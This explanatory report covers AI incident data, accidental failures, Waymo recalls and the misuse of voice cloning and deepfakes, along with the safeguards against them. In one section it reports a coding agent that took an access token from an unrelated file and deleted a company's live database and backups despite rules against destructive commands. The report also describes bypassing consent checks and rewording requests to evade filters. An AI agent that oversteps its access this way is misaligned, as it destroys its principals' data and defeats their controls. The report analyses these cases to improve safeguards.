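Security weaknesses and attacks made up only 1% of the incidents in Rao and colleagues' comparison. According to Hoffmann, most of the attacks in the database were experiments that did no real-world harm. These findings don't show that hacks are rare.

A hack enters a press-based database only if someone notices it, works out that an AI system played a part, and tells a journalist. A fake video of a president reaches the database easily because its makers want people to see it. The invoice used to steal £500 from Ruth contained an instruction to her assistant not to mention the payment. If she notices the missing money, she may think she made a mistake, and the bank may record it as ordinary fraud, so neither has much reason to contact a journalist.

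Companies rarely report AI incidents themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gathered 9,001 incidents from three databases and matched 1,901 of them with company filings. The companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of these. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) also warns that many attacks on AI systems go unreported.

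Companies that report their problems can look worse for it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures involving AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes, and that vendors with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in it. A buyer who compared two vendors by counting their entries might therefore choose the one that publishes less. Safeguards that worked seldom appear in the catalogue, and a whole malware campaign gets one entry, however many victims it had.

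Slow harms are also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. Hoffmann likewise expects the database to under-represent integration harm, because such harm is less spectacular than misuse.

The incidents a database records also depend on what interests the people who maintain it. Of the 25 political incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, 14 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of faked media around an election there and then searched back through the local press. The search found cases that international media had mostly ignored, but it doesn't show whether Kosovo has more deepfakes than other places. Atherton warns readers not to treat such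 clusters as measures of frequency.

### Why rising totals are hard to interpret

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This 55% rise doesn't show that AI products became more dangerous, because people also used AI more in 2025 and journalists may have paid more attention to it. The OECD, which runs its own monitor based on news reports, notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. On the other hand, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which discusses insurance for AI agents, argues that incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine, so more go unreported.

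Mengesha and colleagues show how much the number of uses matters. They estimated how often a chatbot encouraged the idea of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans sought its support about either. There is no public count of these conversations, so the researchers extrapolated from OpenAI's figures, including its estimate that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

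By their estimate, there were 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number with bad responses grew by a factor of about 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. Each conversation had become less likely to go wrong, though a count of bad responses alone would suggest that chatbots were getting worse. Someone planning a crisis service would still need to account for the 1.6 million additional bad responses.

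The estimate is rough, partly because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability that use was rising while harm per conversation was falling, and a 10% probability that both were rising. They assigned the rest to trends too weak to classify.

Their search of the AI Incident Database found only two matching cases for 2024, both suicides. The database is therefore better for learning what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does. To estimate a rate, a team also needs to know how often people used the product without harm. Outside researchers usually have to guess this number, but the provider of Ruth's assistant can look up how many payments the assistant has made.

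## Preventing accidental failures and limiting the damage

When an ordinary program goes wrong, an engineer can usually find the faulty line. If a bank's website charges a fee twice, an engineer can correct the code and check that the fee is charged only once. But when Ruth's assistant transcribes "Hale" as "Hall", no line of code is at fault. The speech model turns sound into text using a very large set of numbers learned from recordings, and no single number causes the error.

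The error may not repeat. The assistant might get "Hale" right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday because of the noise from a boiling kettle. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same typed request can produce different answers. An engineer who tries to reproduce a customer's complaint once and sees no error has therefore learned very little.

The usual fix is to train the model further on examples it got wrong, but this can cause errors on names it used to get right. Suppose the old model gets 30 of 10,000 test commands wrong, and the retrained model corrects 25 of those but gets 15 others wrong. Total errors fall to 20, but some customers who had no trouble before now pay the wrong person. A team should therefore compare the two versions' results on each command as well as their total errors.

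Some errors will reach customers whatever the team does, so the team needs ways to notice and undo errors as well as prevent them.

### Before the release

The team starts by writing down what the product is for and what its limits are. Ruth's assistant might handle payments of up to £1,000, in English, to people she has paid before. The team can then see what to test and which uses it hasn't tested. But these limits have little effect unless the software enforces them. Ruth's father will ask about his tablets whatever the terms of service say, so the assistant has to recognise the question and send him to a pharmacist.

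Narrowing the limits can also be the quickest repair. The driverless taxi company Waymo told the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy, so it tightened its weather limits and updated the cars' maps, according to NHTSA. A limit like this fails if nobody knows that a road is likely to flood.

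Next, the team lists hazards by asking, for each thing the product does, how it could go wrong, who would suffer, and whether anyone could reverse it. The assistant could pay the wrong person, pay twice because Ruth repeated herself, or say it had paid the rent when it hadn't. A test of speech recognition would miss the last two. The list will still leave out hazards nobody thinks of, including anything the team wrongly believes its system can't do.

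Tests need to resemble real use. One simple method is to run the new system alongside the old one, without acting on its output, and look at the cases where they disagree. Hoffmann reports that when Arkansas introduced its algorithm for home-care hours, many people lost hours although their health and needs had not changed since the previous year. A trial run against the previous year's figures would probably have revealed this before anyone lost care. Such a comparison misses errors that both systems share, and it can miss rare ones, since by the rule of three even a long run without failures doesn't rule them out.

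### Staged release, monitoring and recall

A *staged release* gives a new version to a few customers first. Suppose an update raises the assistant's rate of wrong payments from one in a million to one in 100,000. With ten million payments a day, releasing it to everyone would cause about 100 wrong payments on the first day. Releasing it to 1% of customers would cause about one.

An average of one wrong payment a day is hard to notice, though, because there is a 37% chance of seeing none on any given day. After a week the team would expect seven, compared with 0.7 under the old version, and could be fairly sure something had changed. Each stage has to last long enough for errors to show up, and the team will still miss those that depend on the season or on a kind of customer who isn't in the first group.

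Monitoring catches errors that leave a trace. The assistant's records will show a mistaken payment to Hall as a success, so the team has to watch for indirect signs, such as customers who cancel a payment seconds after making it. Monitoring will miss errors that go unnoticed because customers never check their statements.

If the team finds a fault through monitoring, it can *roll back* to the previous version, provided it has kept that version working. This stops new errors but doesn't repay people who have already lost money. In a *recall*, a company formally commits to repairing a product already in use. Car recalls used to require a visit to a garage, but Waymo owns its cars and can update them remotely.

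American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of others on the road. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this problem before the update. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on.

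Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. Its monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, and in October its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. Rolling back to the earlier software might have ended the problem sooner, but it would also have undone any other improvements in the update. By the time Waymo filed the recall in December, all 3,067 vehicles had the fix.

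It is unclear whether the fix worked. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In early December Hafezizadeh, a school transport manager, lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes for four hours of tests. Hafezizadeh says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. The original fault depended on whether the software classified the car as being in someone's way, so tests in a parking lot without normal traffic may have missed the conditions that triggered it.

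Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix in November 2026 because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. But the period after the fix was also much longer, so most of the violations could have occurred then even if the fix reduced their rate. For example, if there had been 12 violations in the eight weeks before the fix and 13 in the following year, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than four-fifths.

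Outsiders can't calculate the real rate because NHTSA's filing keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, although that period includes the summer holidays.

Waymo's first fix for freeway construction zones didn't work. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April 2026 in which cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo took its cars off freeways again, updated their software in June and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

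*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then withdrew freeway rides in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for its 4,488 vehicles. Its interim remedy was to keep them off freeways, which changed their intended use but not how they drive.

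### The agent that deleted a database

Waymo's cars can stop when their software is uncertain. But an agent with access to a company's computers can do damage in seconds that takes days to undo, so the permissions its owner gives it matter a great deal.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a *staging environment*, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. To do so it needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file.

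Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses. He didn't know that it also let anyone who had it delete anything PocketOS kept with Railway, its hosting company. It took the agent one command and nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could then restore was three months old.

PocketOS noticed quickly, and Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but nothing had stopped the command from running. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

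Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks or environments. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did have tokens limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that its design didn't make clear which token to choose. Abdelwahab also explains that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

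According to both accounts, the token could do far more than its job required. If it had been limited to managing web addresses, the agent's command would have failed. If there had been a recent backup somewhere else that Crane could restore himself, PocketOS might have lost a few hours of bookings rather than three months' worth over a busy weekend. A delay before deletion would also have helped. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted the volume immediately.

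Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface and now delays deleting backups too. Abdelwahab writes that the same thing can't happen again, which seems right as long as somebody notices the deletion within two days. The delay would not stop an agent from taking a live database offline or overwriting its records. Railway also promised to review how it presents its tokens. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum started on Railway's forum, a customer still wanted tokens with narrower permissions.

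The agent's instructions already included rules against destructive commands that nobody had asked for. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice to the model, and that enforcement has to come from tokens and interfaces. The main argument for permission limits is that they work even when the model ignores its instructions. But they don't prevent mistakes within the permitted task. An agent whose token covered only web addresses could still have removed the address that PocketOS's customers use.

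When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this a confession. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, as Anthropic found when its agents broke into outside systems, so a team should rely on the command log instead. If the guess was real, the deletion was an ordinary mistake, but taking a token from an unrelated file is harder to excuse.

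### Why a human supervisor is a weak safeguard

Many teams respond to these risks by having a person approve the system's decisions. The English-testing company ETS did this, but its voice software flagged 97% of all tests, and its reviewers invalidated more than half of those. According to Hoffmann, they classed the rest as questionable, so they cleared none of the flagged tests.

When software flags 97% of recordings, a flag carries almost no information. Suppose 10% of candidates had cheated and the software caught every one. About 10.3% of flagged recordings (10 of every 97) would be of cheats, so a flag should have made a reviewer barely more suspicious.

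Hoffmann suggests two explanations. *Automation bias* is the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective and truthful than it is, and *anchoring bias* is the tendency to start from the machine's answer and not move far from it. Both are inferences from the outcome, and it is unclear whether the reviewers knew how to compare voices.

ETS required two reviewers to agree, but this was less safe than it sounds because both judged the same flagged recording. If the flag persuaded the first reviewer, it probably persuaded the second. So if each wrongly accepted one flag in ten, both would probably do so more often than the one time in a hundred expected if their errors were independent.

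Some supervisors have reason to go along with a system even when they doubt it. NarxCare, a tool for American doctors and pharmacists, scores each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Many states require doctors to consult it before prescribing, and in some states police can see the data without a warrant. Hoffmann reports that doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the score, and that patients in real pain have had trouble getting their medicine.

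A supervisor can also wrongly overrule a system's cautious action. On 12 January 2026, two months after the school-bus fix, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) but has not yet determined its cause. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

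There is no reliable cure for these weaknesses. Hoffmann notes that explaining a system's output to its supervisors, a popular remedy, has sometimes made their biases worse. People who know more about AI can also distrust it too much and reject good advice. A team can at least measure how well its supervisors do. ETS could have slipped in recordings from people it knew to be honest and counted how many the reviewers rejected. It could also have asked reviewers to compare the voices before telling them what the software had found. Adding up the reviewers' decisions would have helped too, since totals can reveal a bias that is hard to see in individual cases.

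### Giving people a way to challenge an error

When an error gets past these safeguards, someone like Ruth needs a person with the power to correct it. Hoffmann recommends that deployers set up complaint procedures with human review, because court only helps people who can afford it. People in Arkansas complained about the care algorithm, but its errors weren't found until the lawsuit, so a complaints office needs to be able to check the calculation itself.

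The reviewer should also start from the original evidence. If Ruth says she asked for Hale, someone at the bank should listen to the recording before reading the assistant's transcript, or the review may repeat the mistake. For a decision as serious as deportation, the deployer should wait for the review before acting. The British government began deporting people on the basis of ETS's results, and a successful appeal is worth much less to someone who has already had to leave. Ruth's bank could refund her at once and recover the money from the roofer later.

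Complaints can also reveal faults that monitoring missed, if someone passes them on to the engineers. But people can only complain about errors they know of, and a job applicant wrongly rejected by a scoring program may never learn that software was involved.

### What caution costs

Most of these measures make the product slower or less useful. Suppose the assistant checks with the customer whenever it is unsure of a name, which happens in 5% of payments, and these checks prevent eight of the ten wrong payments a day. Customers would answer 500,000 questions a day, or 62,500 for each wrong payment prevented. At three seconds per question, preventing one wrong payment would take about 52 hours of customers' time. That seems too much to save someone £20 and is debatable even for £500. Customers who face this many questions will also stop reading them. The team would do better to ask only about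 large payments to people the customer has never paid before.

Refusals have a similar drawback. An assistant that declines every question containing the word "tablets" will never give Ruth's father a dangerous dose, but it will refuse to pay his pharmacy bill. Staged releases delay good updates as well as bad ones, including fixes for earlier faults. Testing in real conditions is also expensive, and Hoffmann expects companies to do much less of it unless the law requires it.

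Waymo's withdrawal from freeways is harder to judge. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that were also true on freeways, the withdrawal would put passengers who switch to human drivers in more danger. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driverless trips, and the difference may not be the same on freeways. A car that drives into a construction zone also endangers workers who never chose to ride in it.

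## Limiting misuse, with voice cloning and deepfakes as the main case

Making a product more accurate prevents accidental failures, but it can make misuse worse, because a better copy of a voice is harder to recognise as a fake. The provider also can't find misuse by looking for errors. Its records show only that the fraudster who copied the voice of Ruth's brother uploaded a clip, typed two sentences and got what he asked for. It was fraud because the brother hadn't agreed and Ruth was about to hear the result on the phone. With some effort, the provider can check whether the brother agreed, but it has almost no way of knowing about the phone call.

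### How fraudsters clone a voice

A cloned voice is one kind of *deepfake*, a realistic fake recording, picture or video of a real person made with AI. The model is trained on many hours of speech by many people, and learns how voices differ in pitch, timbre, accent and rhythm. When someone uploads a clip, one part of a typical system turns it into a list of numbers that describes the speaker. Another part combines that list with typed text and generates the speech. The clip can be short because the model has already learned English pronunciation in training, and needs the clip only for what is particular to this speaker. Some systems accept live speech instead of text, so a fraudster can hold a conversation in the cloned voice.

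Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, cites tests by the security firm McAfee in which three seconds of audio produced an 85% match to the original speaker. McAfee sells protection against scams, and the match score doesn't measure how many relatives would be fooled. But the copy may not have to be very good. On the call to Del Mastro, who thought she heard her daughter pleading for help, a man did most of the talking. He played a burst of panicked crying, cut it off, and asked whether Del Mastro was alone. She followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. When she finally called her daughter, she learned that her daughter had been at work the whole time.

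Arshad also reports a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. Only 12% of the reported scams involved AI or a deepfake. The real share may be higher, because victims don't always realise that a voice was fake, but even three times that share would be less than half. A lot of fraud would therefore continue even if AI products had better safeguards.

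### The $129 million impersonation case

Fraudsters can get far more from a company than from a family. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 5 November, announces an indictment of three men accused of defrauding companies around the world. It gives the total as $129 million in the headline and "more than $100 million" in the opening paragraph. Police arrested two of the men in Spain and one in Britain between June and September, and the American extradition requests are still pending. No court has ruled on the charges.

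Associated Press' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes how prosecutors think the scheme worked. An employee, often in the accounting department, would get an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential deal. In a phone or video call that followed, the group used AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes his face. The fake executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm. The group impersonated the lawyer too, and in that role asked for the money.

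If the allegations are true, the scheme exploited employees' caution. An employee who doubted the supposed chief executive could ask the lawyer, but the supposed chief executive had chosen that lawyer. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) reports that one of the men allegedly kept a script with lines to discourage employees from talking to their colleagues. A second opinion is only useful if the employee chooses who gives it, for example by looking up the law firm's number independently and ringing its switchboard.

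The engineering firm Arup lost about $25.6 million in 2024 in a similar way. Arshad reports that a finance worker in Hong Kong suspected phishing until he joined a video call with fakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues he recognised.

It is hard to say which safeguard would have prevented the losses in the American case. Bot Mutiny points out that the department's announcement doesn't name the tools, and that the six losses it lists add up to only $31.9 million, about a quarter of the total. The men may have used a commercial service with weak checks or software that no provider controls.

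### Deciding what to offer

A provider's first safeguard is its choice of features. The company behind Ruth's assistant could let customers clone only their own voices, which is all that a travelling parent needs. It could instead offer only invented voices, or sell cloning only to film studios under contract. A narrower feature protects people however a fraudster words his request, but it also shuts out honest customers, such as a son who wants to restore his late father's voice for a family film. Developers who think mostly about technical faults can easily miss this decision. Rao and colleagues argue for clearer risk reporting so that developers consider early in a model's design how people will use it.

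Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, shows what can happen when a provider offers too much. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and tell Grok in a few words how to alter it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users had the chatbot undress children and put them in sexualised positions. It cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which put the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

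X treated this as misuse, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Vergnolle blames the provider, arguing that it removed its guardrails, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. If she is right, the episode is close to harm by design, because the provider had left the chatbot free to make the pictures. The users who asked for them still meant harm, so a team in X's position would have needed to address both the design and the misuse.

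X also seems to have overlooked the risk in its risk reports. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

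Regulators have been slow to reach a decision. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation in January 2026 and can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform of xAI, which makes Grok. By October, when Ofcom (2026) published an update, it had moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions on Grok. The News International article cites a Reuters finding that Grok had still been producing sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

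The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule as much as it needed to enforce the old ones. (The Commission has fined X €120 million, but that was for breaking transparency rules, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* explains, so it is not a result of the Grok investigation.)

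At least part of the decision looks easy for picture editing, because refusing to undress real people blocks very few honest uses. Voice cloning is harder because the fraudster and the parent want the same feature.

### Proof of the speaker's consent

A provider that does offer cloning can ask for evidence that the speaker agreed. In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested how six companies do this. It concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

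| Company | What it asked for | How a user could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | A ticked box or similar statement that the user had the right to clone the voice | Tick the box |
| Resemble AI | A recording made in real time | Play an existing recording from a computer |
| Descript | A recording of the speaker reading a consent statement | Fake the statement with another cloning service |

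A tick box may remind an honest customer to ask permission, and it lets the provider show afterwards that a dishonest one broke a promise. It won't stop someone who is planning to steal £500. Resemble AI's check would have stopped a user who could only upload a file, but NBC Miami reports that Consumer Reports easily got past it by playing a recording aloud.

IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) says Descript's spoken consent check was easy to bypass, while NBC Miami calls it somewhat effective and says the statement was difficult to fake except with another cloning service. Both can be true, because four other cloning services asked users only to tick a box. A careful company can make its own product hard to abuse, but a spoken statement isn't good evidence of consent while competitors' products can be used to forge one.

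A stricter version would show a new sentence on the screen, give the speaker a few seconds to read it aloud, and compare that recording with the uploaded clip. A holiday video of Ruth's brother would not contain that sentence, so the fraudster would need a second tool to produce it in his voice in time. Live voice conversion might well be able to do that.

Strict checks can also exclude people with the best reasons to use the product. Someone who has lost her speech to motor neurone disease may want to speak in her old voice, but she can't read a new sentence aloud to pass a check, and old recordings may be all she has. A provider could have staff review her request, perhaps with a letter from her clinic, but this costs money and someone could forge the letter.

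Consumer Reports recommends a technical mechanism to confirm consent and warns that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law. Its results are more than a year and a half old, so they are better evidence of how each kind of check fails than of what these companies do today.

### Identity checks and blocked voices

Besides checking that the person whose voice is being cloned has consented, a provider can check who the user is. Claburn reports that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address to open an account. A fraudster can quickly invent both. Requiring a payment card in the user's name, or an identity document, would deter people who don't want a record of what they do and would give investigators a lead.

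Professional criminals can use stolen cards, though, and may be able to pass a selfie check with a face-swapping app. Honest customers have to hand over documents that someone could steal from the provider, and people without a bank account or passport can't join. A reasonable compromise is to ask for little proof of identity from customers who only want an invented voice, and more from those who want to copy a real person's.

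Some providers also keep a list of voices that nobody may clone. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* reports that ElevenLabs' system blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. The software can describe these voices much as it does any other speaker's, store the descriptions, and compare uploaded clips with them. This helps prevent celebrity fakes like those 4chan members made with ElevenLabs' model in 2023.

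Ruth's brother isn't on any list of blocked voices, and the chief executive of a pet food company probably isn't either. Covering everyone who wants protection would mean collecting a voiceprint from each of them, and storing that much sensitive data creates a privacy risk of its own. Even a short list causes some trouble, because a few customers will naturally sound like a politician. A list of blocked names is simpler to run but weaker, since a user can leave out the name and upload the clip or photograph.

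### Request filters and false alarms

A *request filter* is software that checks each user's request, and sometimes the result, and allows or blocks it. Suppose the voice feature gets a million requests a month, of which 100 are malicious, and the filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each month it would flag 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

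The filter catches 95 of the 100 malicious requests, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest ones, which is 9,999. Of its 10,094 alarms, only 95, or 0.9%, are real. This happens even though the filter is working properly, because malicious requests are so rare that a small error rate on honest requests produces far more false alarms than real ones.

The team can usually adjust how suspicious the filter is. The other two settings below are also invented.

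| Setting | Malicious requests caught | Malicious requests missed | Honest requests flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Original | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Strict | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

The strict setting stops four more malicious requests than the original setting and flags about 40,000 more honest ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a malicious request does and how much a refusal hurts an honest user.

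In the earlier invented example, a cloned voice raises a relative's chance of paying from 1% to 3%. If each malicious request leads to one call and each victim loses £500, stopping a malicious request saves £10 on average. Blocking everything that the original setting flags would save £950 and refuse 9,999 honest requests. In purely financial terms, this makes sense only if a refusal costs an honest customer less than about 10p. A parent may not much mind rewording a sentence, but a small publisher would mind an audiobook stopping halfway through.

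The same filter would be much easier to justify on a picture editor where the malicious requests were for sexual images of children. Preventing one such image is well worth refusing 105 people who wanted to brighten a beach photograph. Providers therefore shouldn't use one level of suspicion for everything.

Staff could review flagged requests instead of having the filter block them. At two minutes per alarm, this would take about 336 hours a month, or three and a half hours for each malicious request found. Staff might also start dismissing alarms without checking them properly, since 105 out of 106 would be false. Checking only a group in which misuse is more common would be more efficient. Suppose 80 of the 100 malicious requests are among 10,000 from new accounts that have uploaded someone else's voice. Applying the original filter only to this group would produce 76 real alarms and 99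 false ones. It would also miss 24 malicious requests instead of five, and more once fraudsters learned to wait until their accounts were no longer new.

The 95% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the team measured it on malicious requests it already knew about. A fraudster can reword his request until the filter lets it through, or look for a jailbreak. Limiting the number of attempts helps, as it does against hostile invoices.

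Some malicious requests look harmless from their text alone. "Mum, I've crashed the car and I need your help" could be a line from a radio play, and the clip that Del Mastro heard was mostly crying. A filter is much more likely to catch these requests if a good consent check has already established whose voice is being used and whether that person agreed.

### Watermarks and provenance records

Developers can also add safeguards to the files their tools produce. A *watermark* is a pattern that the generator hides in the sound or picture, too faint for people to notice but detectable by the right software. A *provenance record* is information attached to a file about which tool made it and any edits since, with a digital signature that reveals tampering.

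These are most useful after someone becomes suspicious. If Ruth had a recording of the call, the provider could look for its watermark, confirm that the voice came from its product, and perhaps trace the account. A social network could scan uploads and label fakes automatically.

They would do little to help Ruth during the call, because she has no detector and phone compression may damage the watermark. Provenance records are easier to lose, because taking a screenshot or playing a clip into another microphone creates a new file without the record. A missing mark is therefore poor evidence that something is real. If people come to expect every fake to have a label, unlabelled fakes may become more convincing.

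Provenance records may work better for genuine material, since a photographer or a newspaper has a reason to keep the signature intact. Neither method does much for someone depicted in a fake nude image. Classmates may share the image even though they know it is fake, so labelling it as AI-generated doesn't undo the humiliation.

### Bans, takedown and help for victims

A provider that finds a malicious user can close his account. This stops people who abused the product on impulse, especially if they would lose followers or a paid subscription. It does little against professionals unless the provider also makes it hard to open a new account. If the provider takes a day to notice a fraudster and he can register again in ten minutes, he loses only ten minutes a day. Linking accounts that share a payment card or device makes it harder for him to return.

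The provider shouldn't let the filter ban people by itself. A customer who makes 100 honest requests, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, has a 63% chance of at least one. If the provider closed accounts after the first alarm, it would lose most of its regular customers. It should require stronger evidence before banning someone, such as a complaint from the person whose voice was copied, and give banned users a way to appeal.

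The next step is to remove the pictures and videos. A platform can also compute a fingerprint of each removed image and use it to block copies. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures that stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. Some laws set deadlines for removal. But a platform can't remove a copy saved on someone's phone or sent through a private chat, and a large enough edit can stop the fingerprint from matching. Victims usually have to find an image before they can report it.

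There is nothing to take down after a phone call. Ruth needs her bank to try to stop the payment at once, and the voice provider to preserve its records before anyone deletes them. The provider should accept reports from people without an account, because neither Ruth nor her brother has ever used the voice feature.

People can also partly protect themselves. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor whom Arshad interviewed, recommends that relatives agree on a code word. Her research suggests that people become less guarded when a voice resembles one they know, so it makes sense to use a check that doesn't depend on the voice. A code word costs nothing and works against any cloning tool, but a frightened parent may forget to ask for it, or may believe that the supposedly kidnapped child is too upset to remember it. Hanging up and calling the relative back takes less preparation, though a caller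 who threatens the child will try to prevent it.

### Tools outside the provider's reach

Most of these safeguards depend on the provider running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model, and can then delete the filter, switch off the watermark and ignore the consent form. The developer has no account to close and can't recall the copies, so its most important decision is what to train and publish. It could release a model that speaks only in a fixed set of voices, although a skilled user might be able to train it on a new one. Websites that host models can remove those built for abuse, but other sites may keep copies.

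This weakens the safeguards on commercial products but doesn't make them pointless. Running an open-weight model takes some skill and a suitable computer, while using a website takes only a browser. A gang stealing millions of dollars from companies will make the effort, but a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate or a small-time fraudster who has never installed such software may not. The Grok images suggest that convenience matters a lot, since tools for making fake nudes existed before X's users could make them by replying to a post.

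In 2025, a fraudster turned away by Descript could go to a competitor that only required users to tick a box, which was often easier than using an open-weight tool. Tighter checks at such companies would have removed the easiest routes, even with open-weight tools still available.

### Restriction or open access

People who favour restriction argue that the harm can fall on people who never chose the product. Ruth's brother got nothing from the voice feature, never accepted its terms, and could have avoided the risk only by keeping every recording of his voice offline. The provider earns money from the feature and can add a consent check far more easily than millions of strangers can protect their voices. On this view, it is fair for customers to put up with some inconvenience to protect those strangers.

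People who favour open access point out that nearly all users are honest, as were 9,999 of every 10,000 requests in the filter example. Restrictions burden all of these users, often especially those with unusual needs, such as the woman who has lost her speech. Identity checks end anonymous use, which matters to satirists in countries that jail them. If only a few large companies may offer cloning, they also decide who counts as a legitimate user. Researchers who build detectors need cloned voices to train them on, and many prefer models they can inspect. And if fraudsters can move to another tool, restrictions may impose all these burdens while preventing very little fraud.

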